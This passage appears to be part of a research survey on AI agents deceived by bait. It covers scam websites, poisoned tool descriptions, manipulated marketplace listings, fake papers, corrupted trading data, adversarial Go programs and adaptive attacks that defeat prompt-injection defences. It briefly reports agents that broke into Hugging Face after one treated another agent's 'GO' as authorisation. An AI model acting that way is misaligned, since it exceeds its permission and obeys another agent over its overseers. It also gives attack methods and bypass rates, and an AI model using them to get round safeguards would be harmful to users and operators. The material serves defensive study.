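The evidence that agents read a budget as permission comes mostly from what they wrote about themselves, and a model's stated reason may not be what caused its action. Part of the analysis also relied on automated labelling. If agents did read a budget as permission, stating one might make them more likely to continue after noting a concern, but Wu and colleagues found no clear link. Some failures in the other tests also have nothing to do with permission. One DECEPTICON agent spotted a double negative in a privacy question and called it deceptive, but then got the logic wrong and agreed to share the user's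 data.

The practical advice applies even if the explanation is wrong. Wu and colleagues suggest checking the important terms of a transaction just before the final action. Roy and colleagues want something outside the agent's reasoning to intercept the submission, because the agent's suspicion is too unreliable to trigger it. Supervisor works at the same point, although it would need information about which terms the user would accept.

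### One sentence of warning

ScamWorld also changed the conditions for some of the models and compared matching runs. One change added a one-sentence warning to the task that some sites might be fraudulent and that the agent should check before paying or giving out information.

| Change | Deceived, in percentage points | Detected, in percentage points | Matched runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the warning | −24 | +25 | 1,131 |
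| Saying that payments are real and irreversible | −1 | +2 | 1,131 |
| Hiding the web address | +2 | −2 | 966 |
| Removing fake reviews, seals and team pages | +5 | −5 | 237 |
| Allowing visits to other websites | +1 | −5 | 80 |

The warning cut deception from about 25% to under 2% for the three models tested (Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash). With the warning, an agent on the site promising an 8000% return stopped at its first step and pointed out both the return and the fake endorsement.

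The other changes made little difference. Letting two models visit other websites couldn't help because neither did so in 100 episodes. Removing the fake reviews and seals may have made scams slightly harder to detect, but that result could be due to chance.

When told that the money was real, the agents avoided 77 deceptions that had previously fooled them but fell for 61 new ones. Mistaking it for play money was apparently not why they paid. The changes in both directions also show how much results can vary between runs.

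If agents treat a request as permission, the warning should help by narrowing what the request permits. As expected, agents given the warning detected the deception in 130 of the 132 episodes where they had previously named a risk but were still deceived. They also detected it in 146 of the 155 deceived episodes where they had named no risk, so the warning must also have prompted them to look for problems, or to mention ones they had previously passed over.

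Warnings did much less in the other experiments. Roy and colleagues' instruction to stop and reflect reduced leaks of critical information from 73% to 49% overall, but barely affected Llama 4 Scout. In the AgentBait tests, safety advice in the agent's instructions was the weakest defence. ScamWorld used newer models, which may follow such advice better, and its sites always had a red flag to find. No experiment has tried the same warning on the same models across all these kinds of page, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Telling an agent to check would help less on a real scam site that looks normal until after the payment.

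The warning lowered completion on the legitimate sites by 3 percentage points, much less than the 24-point drop in deception. With the warning, the three models failed 5 of 159 legitimate tasks, and Qwen accounted for four of the failures. The value of the warning depends on how often an agent encounters scams in practice, and ScamWorld has about seven scam sites for every legitimate one. Completion could also fall further on the open web, because some of the fake trust signals appeared only on the scam sites, which may have made the legitimate ones easier to tell apart.

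## False attractions in the choice of tools, sellers and trade routes, 2025 to 2026

The agents in ScamWorld started on a particular website and had to decide whether to complete a task there. An agent that needs a tool, a seller or a trade route must first choose among several candidates, and it usually ranks them by information they supply themselves, such as tool descriptions, seller listings and exchange pool prices. Whoever controls that information can get a candidate ranked first even if it isn't the best choice, much as a black hole in a network attracts traffic by advertising a better route than any real one.

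### Tools with attractive descriptions

Many agents can use tools made by strangers, such as a program that looks up share prices. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to such tools. According to *ToolTweak* (2025), models choose a tool mostly by its name, its description and the inputs it asks for. The tool's maker writes all three.

Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, tested whether a hostile tool's description alone could get an agent to use it. They had a language model write descriptions that did not rely on planted commands, measured how often a test agent chose each one, and kept revising the most successful. The agents then worked through ten kinds of simulated job, such as managing a portfolio, with access to a fictional user's personal details and instructions not to disclose them.

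The table shows how often the agents used the hostile tool. The safety instruction told them to reject tools that looked hostile or abnormal.

| Model | Attacker knew the agent's field and tools | Same, with safety instruction | Attacker knew neither | Same, with safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 96% | 89% | 83% | 61% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 95% | 90% | 77% | 58% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 95% | 94% | 39% | 33% |
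| GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 77% | 23% | 11% |

The safety instruction helped most against descriptions written without knowledge of the agent's work. A second defence rewrote the user's request to remove injected text. It made little difference, which is unsurprising because the request contained no injected text.

Agents that used the tool nearly always gave it the private details it was designed to collect. When the attacker knew what field the agents worked in, the three open models still completed at least 97% of their tasks, so a user would have had little reason to notice. However, all four models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

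An agent with thousands of tools can't consider every tool's description. A search program first shortlists the descriptions closest in meaning to the request, and the language model chooses from the shortlist. In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built ToolHijacker, which writes a tool description with one part aimed at each step. They developed the descriptions using substitute requests, tools and models, without access to those they would later target.

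A single hostile entry among 9,650 honest ones reached the shortlist of five at least 95% of the time. Across eight models and two tool libraries, agents chose the hostile tool in 70% to 100% of cases. In a smaller test with GPT-4o, an entry containing only the part aimed at the search program always made the shortlist, but the model chose it 5% of the time. When the entry had both parts, the model chose it 99% of the time. So a relevant description was not enough to beat several honest tools that could do the same job.

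Shi and colleagues call this prompt injection, but they say their tool descriptions contain no obvious commands. This makes the descriptions closer to bait and helps explain why defences against injection failed. Two models trained to ignore commands in outside text still chose the hostile tool at least 87% of the time. The best of three detectors caught six of 28 hostile entries, and the worst caught none. The experiment ended when the model chose a tool, so it did not measure how often harm followed.

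Simple filters can also backfire. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) tested poisoned descriptions closer to ordinary prompt injection. It reports attack success rates above 82% on most models and finds that some guardrails made matters worse.

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that agents accept tools only from listed providers, check digital signatures, and raise an alert if a description changes after approval. The alert would catch a tool whose description becomes malicious later. But a signature only identifies the publisher, and a description that was false from the start can stay the same and trigger no alert.

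Other defences limit what a hostile tool can do. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) isolates tools from one another while the agent plans, so that one tool's description has less influence on how the agent uses the rest. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested defences for a system that lets web pages offer tools to agents. With the defences in place, agents still called the hostile tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker. A cap on a trading bot's approvals likewise works even when the bot takes the bait.

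### Exaggeration without an attacker

Ordinary sellers have the same incentive to write attractive descriptions. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which edits to a tool's description, such as assertive wording and usage examples, made two models use the tool more than ten times as often. The paper compares tool directories to Akerlof's market for used cars, because a directory can stop being informative if buyers can't verify its descriptions.

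*Toolflation* (2026) studied a market in which AI agents sold real tools and wrote the tools' descriptions. Although their instructions were neutral, the agents began tailoring the descriptions to appeal to AI buyers. The researchers checked each claim against the evidence the seller had seen and against what the tool returned. Most earlier experiments used identical or simulated tools, so they could show that a description sways a buyer but not what the buyer loses as a result.

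An exaggerated description isn't necessarily bait, since the seller may believe it or may be overstating only slightly. But other 2026 experiments that *Toolflation* cites come closer to bait. In one, selling agents told to beat a rival claimed features their products lacked, even when they were also told to be honest. In another, sellers advertised high quality and shipped low quality.

Agents can also now act on these claims with less supervision. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes x402, a payment protocol that lets an agent pay for data or a service within an ordinary web request, without a person approving each payment. At the start of 2026, x402 had early users but was not yet a formal standard.

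### Manipulated listings and the first offer

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market of such agents. In the experiments, some agents looked for restaurants or contractors on behalf of customers, while others represented the businesses, answered questions and made offers. The customers' agents then chose an offer and paid.

To test manipulation, the researchers gave some businesses fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or injected commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though a strongly worded injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and injected commands often diverted all their payments to the manipulative business. The fake awards and reviews, which were the closest to bait, worked especially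 well on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

Models that resisted false claims could still favor whichever offer arrived first. Agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and rarely accepted the third. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o took the first offer every time in some tests. In its most balanced result, GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. A business's position in the search results had much less effect on the stronger models' choices.

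Taking the first of several identical offers doesn't hurt a customer, so these rates don't measure harm by themselves. A separate experiment suggests that the habit can hurt customers when offers differ. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers, although longer conversations may also have confused them.

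An adversary facing such an agent needs a quick offer more than an attractive one. If the trap arrives first, the agent may never compare it with an honest offer, and a rule against unusually good offers wouldn't catch it. A marketplace could remove this advantage by holding all offers until a deadline and showing them together.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also describes ABxLab, an experiment in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive messages had large, predictable effects on several models' choices. *Advertising to Agents* cites evidence that shopping agents penalise products labelled as sponsored. This puts sellers who disclose their advertising at a disadvantage to those who hide it.

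### Poisoned search results and fake papers

Research agents also choose among sources, and a false source can waste their time or mislead them. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built Potemkin, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return, and used it for two kinds of attack.

The first planted false passages in search results while agents checked factual claims. The five original models gave wrong verdicts 8% of the time without the attack, 40% when one result in ten was false and 58% when five in ten were. These rates exclude cases where the agent declined to give a verdict. Passages in the style of a neutral news report misled agents more often than informal rumours or formal passages full of citations and statistics.

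The second attack is closer to bait. Researchers added fake papers to a collection of real ones that agents searched while writing literature reviews. A fake paper looked like a useful source, but its references led to more fakes and eventually back to the first. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B followed these trails in about 95% of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25%. Llama-3-70B did so in 6%, but mainly because it rarely used its tools properly. It looked up a paper and followed its references in 8 of 450 runs, and 7 of those 8 ended up in the trap.

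Agents circled repeatedly in only 0.9% of 2,308 runs, although Zhan and colleagues describe them as falling into infinite loops. Each agent was also limited to ten tool calls. The usual harm was wasted effort. Apart from Llama, the models that entered a trap used between 44% and 73% of their lookups on fake papers.

The researchers later repeated both attacks on newer models, with half the search results poisoned.

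| Model | Wrong verdicts from poisoned search | Followed a fake paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5 | 47% | 99% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52% | 71% |

In Zhan and colleagues' results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did best on both tests, and among the original models Qwen2.5 did worst on both. These results don't support their claim that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other, but five models are too few to establish a pattern in either direction.

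The researchers also used statistical models to test whether the factors that predicted success in one attack could predict success in the other, and the models did little better than chance. This suggests that the attacks work in different ways, though a careful AI model could still resist both. Doing well on one test does not guarantee safety on the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, resisted most false search results but followed fake papers in 58% of runs.

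In this setting, telling agents to scrutinise tool outputs cut the success rate of poisoned searches from 41% to 14% and that of fake papers from 48.5% to zero, but it also cut the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks from 83% to 54%. The one-sentence warning in ScamWorld did much less harm. The experiments used different models and tasks, so the wording alone can't account for the difference. One possible reason is that research agents get nearly all their evidence from their tools, so they have little to work with once they distrust them.

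### How one false input spreads

An agent that trades shares can act on a false input and then base its next decisions on the result. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) replayed a month of US share prices to trading agents built on language models, each starting with $5,000. They tested adaptive agents, which chose their own tools and actions, and procedural agents, which followed fixed steps. They corrupted one part of the system at a time.

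In one test that resembled bait, a hijacked data tool falsely reported that Microsoft and Apple shares had fallen by about 60%. The adaptive agent took this for a discount and spent 78% of its cash on them. The next day the tool reported a rebound, and the agent sold everything. On the third day it did nothing because it wrongly believed that it still owned the Apple shares, which was also a bad decision.

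Most of the other tests corrupted the agent's news, instructions or records without offering it an opportunity. In the worst case, a procedural agent's records always showed that it owned a certain stock, so it kept selling it. The agent was in fact selling borrowed shares, which loses money when the price rises, and it lost about 61% of its capital.

By contrast, an adaptive agent kept buying a stock because its records always showed that it owned none. It gained 9.8%, compared with 7.8% without the tampering, because the stock's price happened to rise. A profit therefore doesn't show that an agent is working properly. The results are also noisy. The procedural agent earned 5.8% while reading fake news but only about 0.9% in undisturbed runs. The experiment used one month of prices and left out trading fees, so it is better evidence of how errors spread than of how much they usually cost.

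### How an exchange router picks pools

The same token often trades in several pools. A program called a router estimates how many tokens each pool would return for an order of a given size, then sends the order to the pool or combination of pools that would return the most after fees.

Suppose one pool holds 100 ETH and 100,000 tokens, and another holds 25 ETH and 25,000 tokens. Ignoring fees, 10 ETH would buy 9,091 tokens from the larger pool. Sending 8 ETH to the larger pool and 2 ETH to the smaller one would buy 9,259 tokens, because each smaller order moves its pool's price less.

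A third pool might hold 0.01 ETH and 20 tokens. Its starting price is half that of the others, but 10 ETH would buy fewer than 20 tokens there. A router that compared only starting prices would choose it. A good router calculates the result for the whole order, but it still needs the right list of pools and accurate quotes. The JaredFromSubway attacker exploited a similar search for the best path by planting pools in which trades really were profitable.

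The minimum number of tokens that a trader agrees to accept may not prevent a bad trade, because software often sets it slightly below the quote. If the router has chosen a terrible route, the quote and the minimum will both be far too low. Comparing the quote with a price from an independent source would reveal the problem.

In July 2026, a trade exchanged about $2 million of ether for tokens worth about $14,500, a loss of more than 99%. If the whole order went through one pool using Uniswap V2's formula, and the $14,500 reflects the price before the trade, the pool held only about $14,600 of ether beforehand. Any neglected pool of that size would have given the same result, so these figures don't show that anyone set the pool up as a trap.

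A large profit for someone afterwards also wouldn't prove that the pool was a trap. Under the same assumptions, anyone who sold the same number of tokens back to the pool could have taken out the $2 million, minus fees. Searchers' bots compete for such windfalls, so the winner might have had nothing to do with the pool's creation. Proving that the pool was bait would require evidence connecting it to an adversary, such as evidence that someone created it to attract the order or manipulated its quote. Without such evidence, the loss is an example of bad routing and can't be counted as a known case of poisoned routing.

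## Attempts to teach agents suspicion, 2022 to 2026

People use the word "training" for three ways of making an agent suspicious. The first is an instruction in the prompt, such as the one-sentence warning in ScamWorld, which works only while it is in the prompt. The second is a change to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and this change stays with the model wherever it runs. The third is a check outside the model that can block an action regardless of what the model has concluded, such as AgentBait's Supervisor module or the thresholds for suspiciously new network routes.

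A model can ignore an instruction to be suspicious, and suspicion learned from one set of traps may not extend to a new one. An outside check can only catch what its designer thought to look for.

### A Go program that walks into traps

Researchers used the board game Go for an early test of whether changing a program's weights could stop it from falling for traps. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches ahead through many positions before choosing a move.

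Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. Its first trick was to get KataGo to pass too early, so that the program could end the game while ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers blocked the trick with an outside check, a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result. The trick then failed in all 1,000 test games, and KataGo played about as well as before.

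The attacker was then retrained against the protected version and found a different weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. The attacker was not a strong player in general, and amateurs could beat it.

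The ring attack works much like bait. It doesn't change KataGo's goal or how it chooses moves. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

To counter the ring attack, KataGo's developers changed its training in December 2022 so that 0.08% of the games it played against itself started from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the attacker won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half the computing power of its original training. It began to win again with a slightly different version of the ring, taking 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

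### Stronger defences for KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of changing KataGo's network. The first was practice from hand-picked positions, which KataGo's developers were already using. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The third used a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from how the usual type processes the board.

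| Defence | Games won by the earlier attacks | Games won by a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from hand-picked positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds against new attackers | a few per cent | 90% |
| A different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

The new attack that beat the defence based on hand-picked positions used 8% of the computing power that had gone into that defence, and the one that beat the nine rounds of training used 26%. More search helped KataGo in some cases. After the nine rounds, the attacker's win rate fell to 42% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move, but the different type of network still lost 78% of its games with that much search.

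KataGo's developer explained the repeated failures in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their work. Rings come in an enormous number of variations, and KataGo encounters too few of them in practice games to learn them well. Each attacker finds one or two that KataGo handles badly, and practising against those leaves it vulnerable to the rest. Tseng and colleagues note that human players find the variations about equally easy to handle.

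The gift attack, a new attack that does not use a ring, leads KataGo to give up two stones in a shape where it could normally capture one back. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier whole-board position, and the attacker arranges the game so that this rule blocks the recapture. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 positions per move, but did worse when KataGo searched further.

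The repetition rule acts as a hidden condition, much like the block on sales in a honeypot token. KataGo's network receives a signal marking the moves that the rule forbids, but its developer's best guess was that the network had learned to ignore the rule because it almost never matters. The same shape appears fairly often in ordinary games, where it is harmless.

An agent that learns from ordinary offers could fail in the same way. If a condition is harmless in nearly all of them, the agent will learn to ignore it, and an adversary can build a trap around the rare case where the condition is harmful.

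In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the newest attacks, including the gift attack, to the training data. Another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 positions per move. *Beyond the Board* reports a 27% win rate for an earlier attack on the December 2023 network with the same amount of search, so the added positions had not clearly made KataGo safer against a new attacker. KataGo's training site announced strong new networks in March and April 2026, but the announcements don't mention resistance to attack. There appears to be no later published test of KataGo against newly trained attackers.

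### Agents with a bad adviser

In July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, one agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on a shared message board, and the first took this as authorisation and ran the code. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) cites this episode as a reason to study vigilance, the ability to tell good advice from bad.

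Six models attempted 24 tasks of three kinds. In four tasks, the agent had to find a safe download among websites offering pirated games, some of which carried viruses. In ten, it chose among four online listings, one of them a scam. In the other ten, it chose which of four proposed code changes would repair a security flaw. A separate model, GPT-5, had the right answer and gave the agent advice at every step. In some runs it was instructed to help the agent, and in others to mislead it.

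Without advice, the agents solved about 71% of the tasks. Good advice raised this by 20 percentage points, and bad advice lowered it by 41. Yet when asked, the agents could usually tell good advice from bad. On a scale from −1 to 1, they gave an average rating of 0.54 to actions recommended by good advice and −0.47 to those recommended by bad advice. ScamWorld's agents had shown the same gap between recognising a risk and acting on it.

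Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies without changing any weights. In one, they warned the agent that the advice might be helpful or manipulative and told it to follow the advice only if it believed the advice was correct. In the other, an outside program, which they call a vigilance harness, decided whether to follow the advice.

| | Success with bad advice | Success with good advice |
|---|---|---|
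| No protection | about 31% | 91% |
| Warning in the prompt | about 49% | about 76% |
| Outside program | about 67% | about 74% |

On average, agents using the outside program did about as well as agents with no adviser, whichever kind of advice they received. These averages don't support the paper's claim that the program largely keeps the benefit of good advice.

The program's arithmetic explains why. It asks the model three questions in separate conversations: which action the advice recommends, how good that action is, and what the model would do by itself. The model doesn't see the advice when it answers the last two. If the recommended action differs from the model's own choice, the program compares two numbers. One is $\tau$, the model's estimated success rate without advice, and the other is $\lambda$, the program's current trust in the adviser. It follows the advice only if $\lambda$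 is larger. If the trust starts at one half, then after a single rating $v$ it becomes

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{v|v|}{4}.$$

A rating of 0.54, the average for good advice, raises trust to only 0.57. If a model succeeds 70% of the time by itself, the program would overrule the model's choice only if the rating exceeded 0.89. The shopping and coding tasks each involve a single decision, so trust cannot build up, and the program will nearly always ignore the adviser.

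Since neither remedy involved learning, the experiment can't show whether trained vigilance would transfer to new tasks. The same warning recovered 28 points in web navigation and 25 in shopping, but less than one point in the coding tasks, where the outside program recovered 22.5. A prompt can also make attacking agents suspicious. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, cite one that correctly identified honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt told it what to look for and in 19% when it did not.

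The outside program would help less against bait. An agent can ignore an adviser's message and judge the options without it, but in a bait opportunity the deceptive signal is part of the option. If a fake listing is convincing enough, the model will rate it well too.

### Training for profit

Agents that lose money when others cheat them might learn distrust from being trained to make money. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, looked for this effect in simulated bargaining. In their example, a buyer could get a bag of rice elsewhere for $2 and a seller could sell it elsewhere for $1, so both would gain from any price in between. In each round, both agents sent a message and a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Some agents knew what price the other side could get elsewhere, while others knew only the range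 it came from.

The researchers first tested five models without further training. A judging model rated each uninformed agent's trust from 0 (very distrustful) to 4 (fully trusting). When only the other side knew both limits, the average scores were between 2.25 and 2.69, or slightly trusting. The informed agents often made misleading claims about their own limits.

Even so, the uninformed agents usually got the better deal, so an agent can sound trusting and still bargain hard. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, for example, an uninformed buyer captured 70% of the available gain. Because uninformed agents didn't know the other side's limit, about two thirds of their opening offers went past it. The informed agents then made concessions instead of using what they knew.

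Miceli-Barone and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by rewarding it for its share of the gain, with no reward if there was no deal. Training the buyer lowered the price by 45% of the gap between the two limits. Training the seller raised it by 35% or 47% of the gap, depending on the training method. Training also made the agents less honest, by up to 0.72 points on a similar four-point scale.

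Training did not make buyers more suspicious. When neither side knew the other's limit, trained buyers became slightly more credulous, by 0.11 points, and the increase appeared in about ten separate training runs. The result comes from a single small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, but it does not support the idea that agents develop distrust on their own when they train for profit.

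The agents had little reason to learn distrust in the bargaining game. The buyer's limit was always higher than the seller's, so an honest bargain was always available, and refusing every offer earned nothing. The buyer also always received the goods. Training for profit can teach an agent to avoid a trap only if the trap costs it money during training, and these games contained no hidden conditions.

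With one of the training methods, the trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. In the rice example, a line of ordinary code that rejected any bid above $2 would have prevented this, even if the buyer believed the seller's claims.

### Browser agents and hostile pages

Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models to help browser agents resist hostile pages. In November 2025, Anthropic described training Claude on simulated web pages that contained malicious instructions, rewarding it for recognising the instructions and refusing to follow them. It also used checks outside the model to scan incoming content for such instructions. It then tested the result with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. Of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% with the newest safeguards.

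Anthropic's later announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, describes another outside check. Before Claude enters text or opens a new website, a classifier compares the action with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match. On a harder set of attacks from professional testers, 3.8% of those that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded without the outside checks, and none succeeded with them.

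The same tests show how much a success rate depends on the attacks used. In the original test, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025. The rate was 16.7% for the harder attacks, though some other test conditions had also changed.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a more active method for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI trained another model to write injections, test them on a simulated copy of the agent, and revise them after reading the agent's reasoning. One of this model's emails caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that work. The article gives no success rates.

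All of this work concerns injected instructions, not attractive false offers. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which makes them more like bait, but it was still describing prompt injection. Anthropic's summary of its safety tests on Claude Opus 5 as an agent lists malicious use, influence operations and prompt injection, but not deceptive offers.

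Scans for instructions can't catch bait that contains none, and the check on Claude's actions would probably miss much of it too. That check looks for actions that don't match the user's request, and paying Guardio's fake shop for the Apple Watch would have matched it.

None of these projects trained a model directly on offers that were too good to be true, though other researchers may have tried it and companies may do so without publishing it. Such training would be harder to set up than training against injections. An agent should ignore instructions on a page that conflict with the user's request, but the right response to a remarkable bargain depends on whether it is genuine, and two identical pages can lead to different outcomes. Punishing the agent for accepting any remarkable offer would teach it to refuse genuine bargains too.

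### Attackers who study the defence

New attackers repeatedly beat KataGo's trained defences, and defences for language models have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules). For most of these defences, the developers had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. But they had usually tested them against a fixed list of known attacks or weak automated ones.

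Nasr and colleagues used programs that improved each attack based on its results. They also ran a contest with more than 500 people. All three kinds of defence failed.

| Kind of defence | Example | Success of the improved attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Repeating the user's request after untrusted text | over 95% |
| Change to the weights | MetaSecAlign, trained on examples of injections | 96% |
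| Outside check | PIGuard, which scans text for injections | 71% |
| Outside check | MELON, which reruns the agent with a harmless request and compares its actions | 95% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded only about 1% of the time when the request was repeated and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The improved attacks beat MELON 76% of the time, even without using knowledge of how it worked. Human attackers got past the defenses in every scenario they tried.

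These results do not directly measure resistance to bait, but an adversary setting bait can adapt in the same way, as Worsley did by pricing the Salmonella orders to suit sandwich bots.

A defence can still be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it. OpenAI says it aims to keep raising the cost of exploitation. Nasr and colleagues themselves regard detectors as a useful but limited part of a defence, because detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks. In their experiments, they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break.

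The Go experiments give some idea of how much harder KataGo became to attack after training. After its nine rounds of training, Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker from an early starting point. This attacker won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096, where the original ring attack had won 97%, and further training had stopped helping. The attacker from the ninth round did much better, so KataGo was harder to beat but still not safe.

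An attacker who can keep trying has a large advantage. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong injection succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed more than 99% of the time. The observed 63% suggests that some situations were much harder to attack than others.

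A higher cost deters attackers only if they can't earn enough to justify it. Suppose a trap costs $10,000 to develop and earns $50 per victim, so it breaks even after 200 victims. If better training raises the development cost to $100,000, the attacker needs 2,000 victims, and many scams will no longer be worth running. But a trap that fools one agent will often fool others built on the same model, which makes it easier to reach many victims. Against a single rich target, such as a trading bot that could lose $7.5 million, the extra $90,000 would hardly matter.

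Defenders can also adapt. According to Nasr and colleagues, training in image recognition has produced meaningful resistance only when it included a continuing search for new attacks, and then only against the types of attack covered by the search. OpenAI's method is closer to this than training on a fixed collection of attacks would be. But finding attacks can take a lot of computing power. In KataGo's nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training KataGo to beat them.

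### Limits on spending and permissions

To compare suspicion with a spending limit, suppose an agent sees 1,000 offers, 20 of which are traps that could each cost it $1,000. It falls for 25% of the traps without a warning and 2% with one, roughly the rates for three models in ScamWorld. Suppose also that an adaptive attacker can redesign the traps so that 90% work, with or without the warning.

| Protection | Expected loss from ordinary traps | Expected loss from redesigned traps |
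|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $18,000 |
| Warning only | $400 | $18,000 |
| Limit of $50 per offer | $250 | $900 |
| Warning and limit | $20 | $900 |

The warning helps against ordinary traps, but only the spending limit keeps losses down after the attacker adapts. The limit also blocks legitimate purchases of more than $50 unless the user intervenes. As with JaredFromSubway's approvals, the limit has to cover the total as well as each payment, or an attacker can sell the agent worthless goods for $49 many times over.

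A spending limit doesn't protect passwords or personal data, so agents need limits on access too. OpenAI recommends keeping its browser agent logged out of all accounts unless the task requires logging in, and giving it narrow tasks. Anthropic's safety guide for Claude in Chrome lists adjustable permissions, a blocklist of high-risk sites and confirmation requests for certain risky actions. Withholding access to the user's accounts stops the agent from giving them away even to scam sites that nobody has reported yet, which a blocklist would miss.

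Confirmation requests offer limited protection because they pass the decision to a user who may know no more about a shop than the agent does. They are useful when the agent is about to pay the wrong person, but help less when a fake shop offers exactly what the user wanted. People also find constant requests tiresome. Claude in Chrome once needed approval for every action, but Anthropic now lets it act without approval if the action passes a safety check.

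Limits are most useful when the largest honest transaction is small or the agent can work without access to anything valuable. Some tasks meet neither condition. An agent renting a flat for someone may need permission to pay a $1,500 deposit, and a fraudulent landlord can ask for the same amount. Protecting the user's money then depends on the agent, or someone it asks, recognizing the fraud.

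## How trained suspicion can be tested

An agent may fall for fewer traps after training because it has become suspicious of unusually attractive offers, memorised the scams in its training data, or become reluctant to act at all. Each of these lowers the deception rate, the share of trap episodes in which the agent takes the harmful final action. To tell them apart, a test needs familiar traps, unfamiliar traps and honest offers.

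The invented figures below show how often three such agents might accept each kind of offer.

| Agent | Honest, ordinary terms | Honest, generous terms | Unfamiliar trap, ordinary terms | Unfamiliar trap, generous terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to act | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Recognises only familiar scams | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Checks attractive offers | 95% | 85% | 95% | 20% |

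The second agent might accept only 5% of familiar scams and look like the safest of the three. An agent that refused generous offers without checking them would turn down honest and dishonest ones equally often.

### Reluctance and incompetence can look like safety

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error. In its benchmark, an AI attacker poses as a relative, a colleague or a company and messages an agent that controls a user's simulated payment, shopping and work apps. In a separate set of tasks, the user's real contacts make legitimate requests. The attack figures below are for the Chinese version of the benchmark.

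| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety instructions | 0.6% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 38.8% | 5% |

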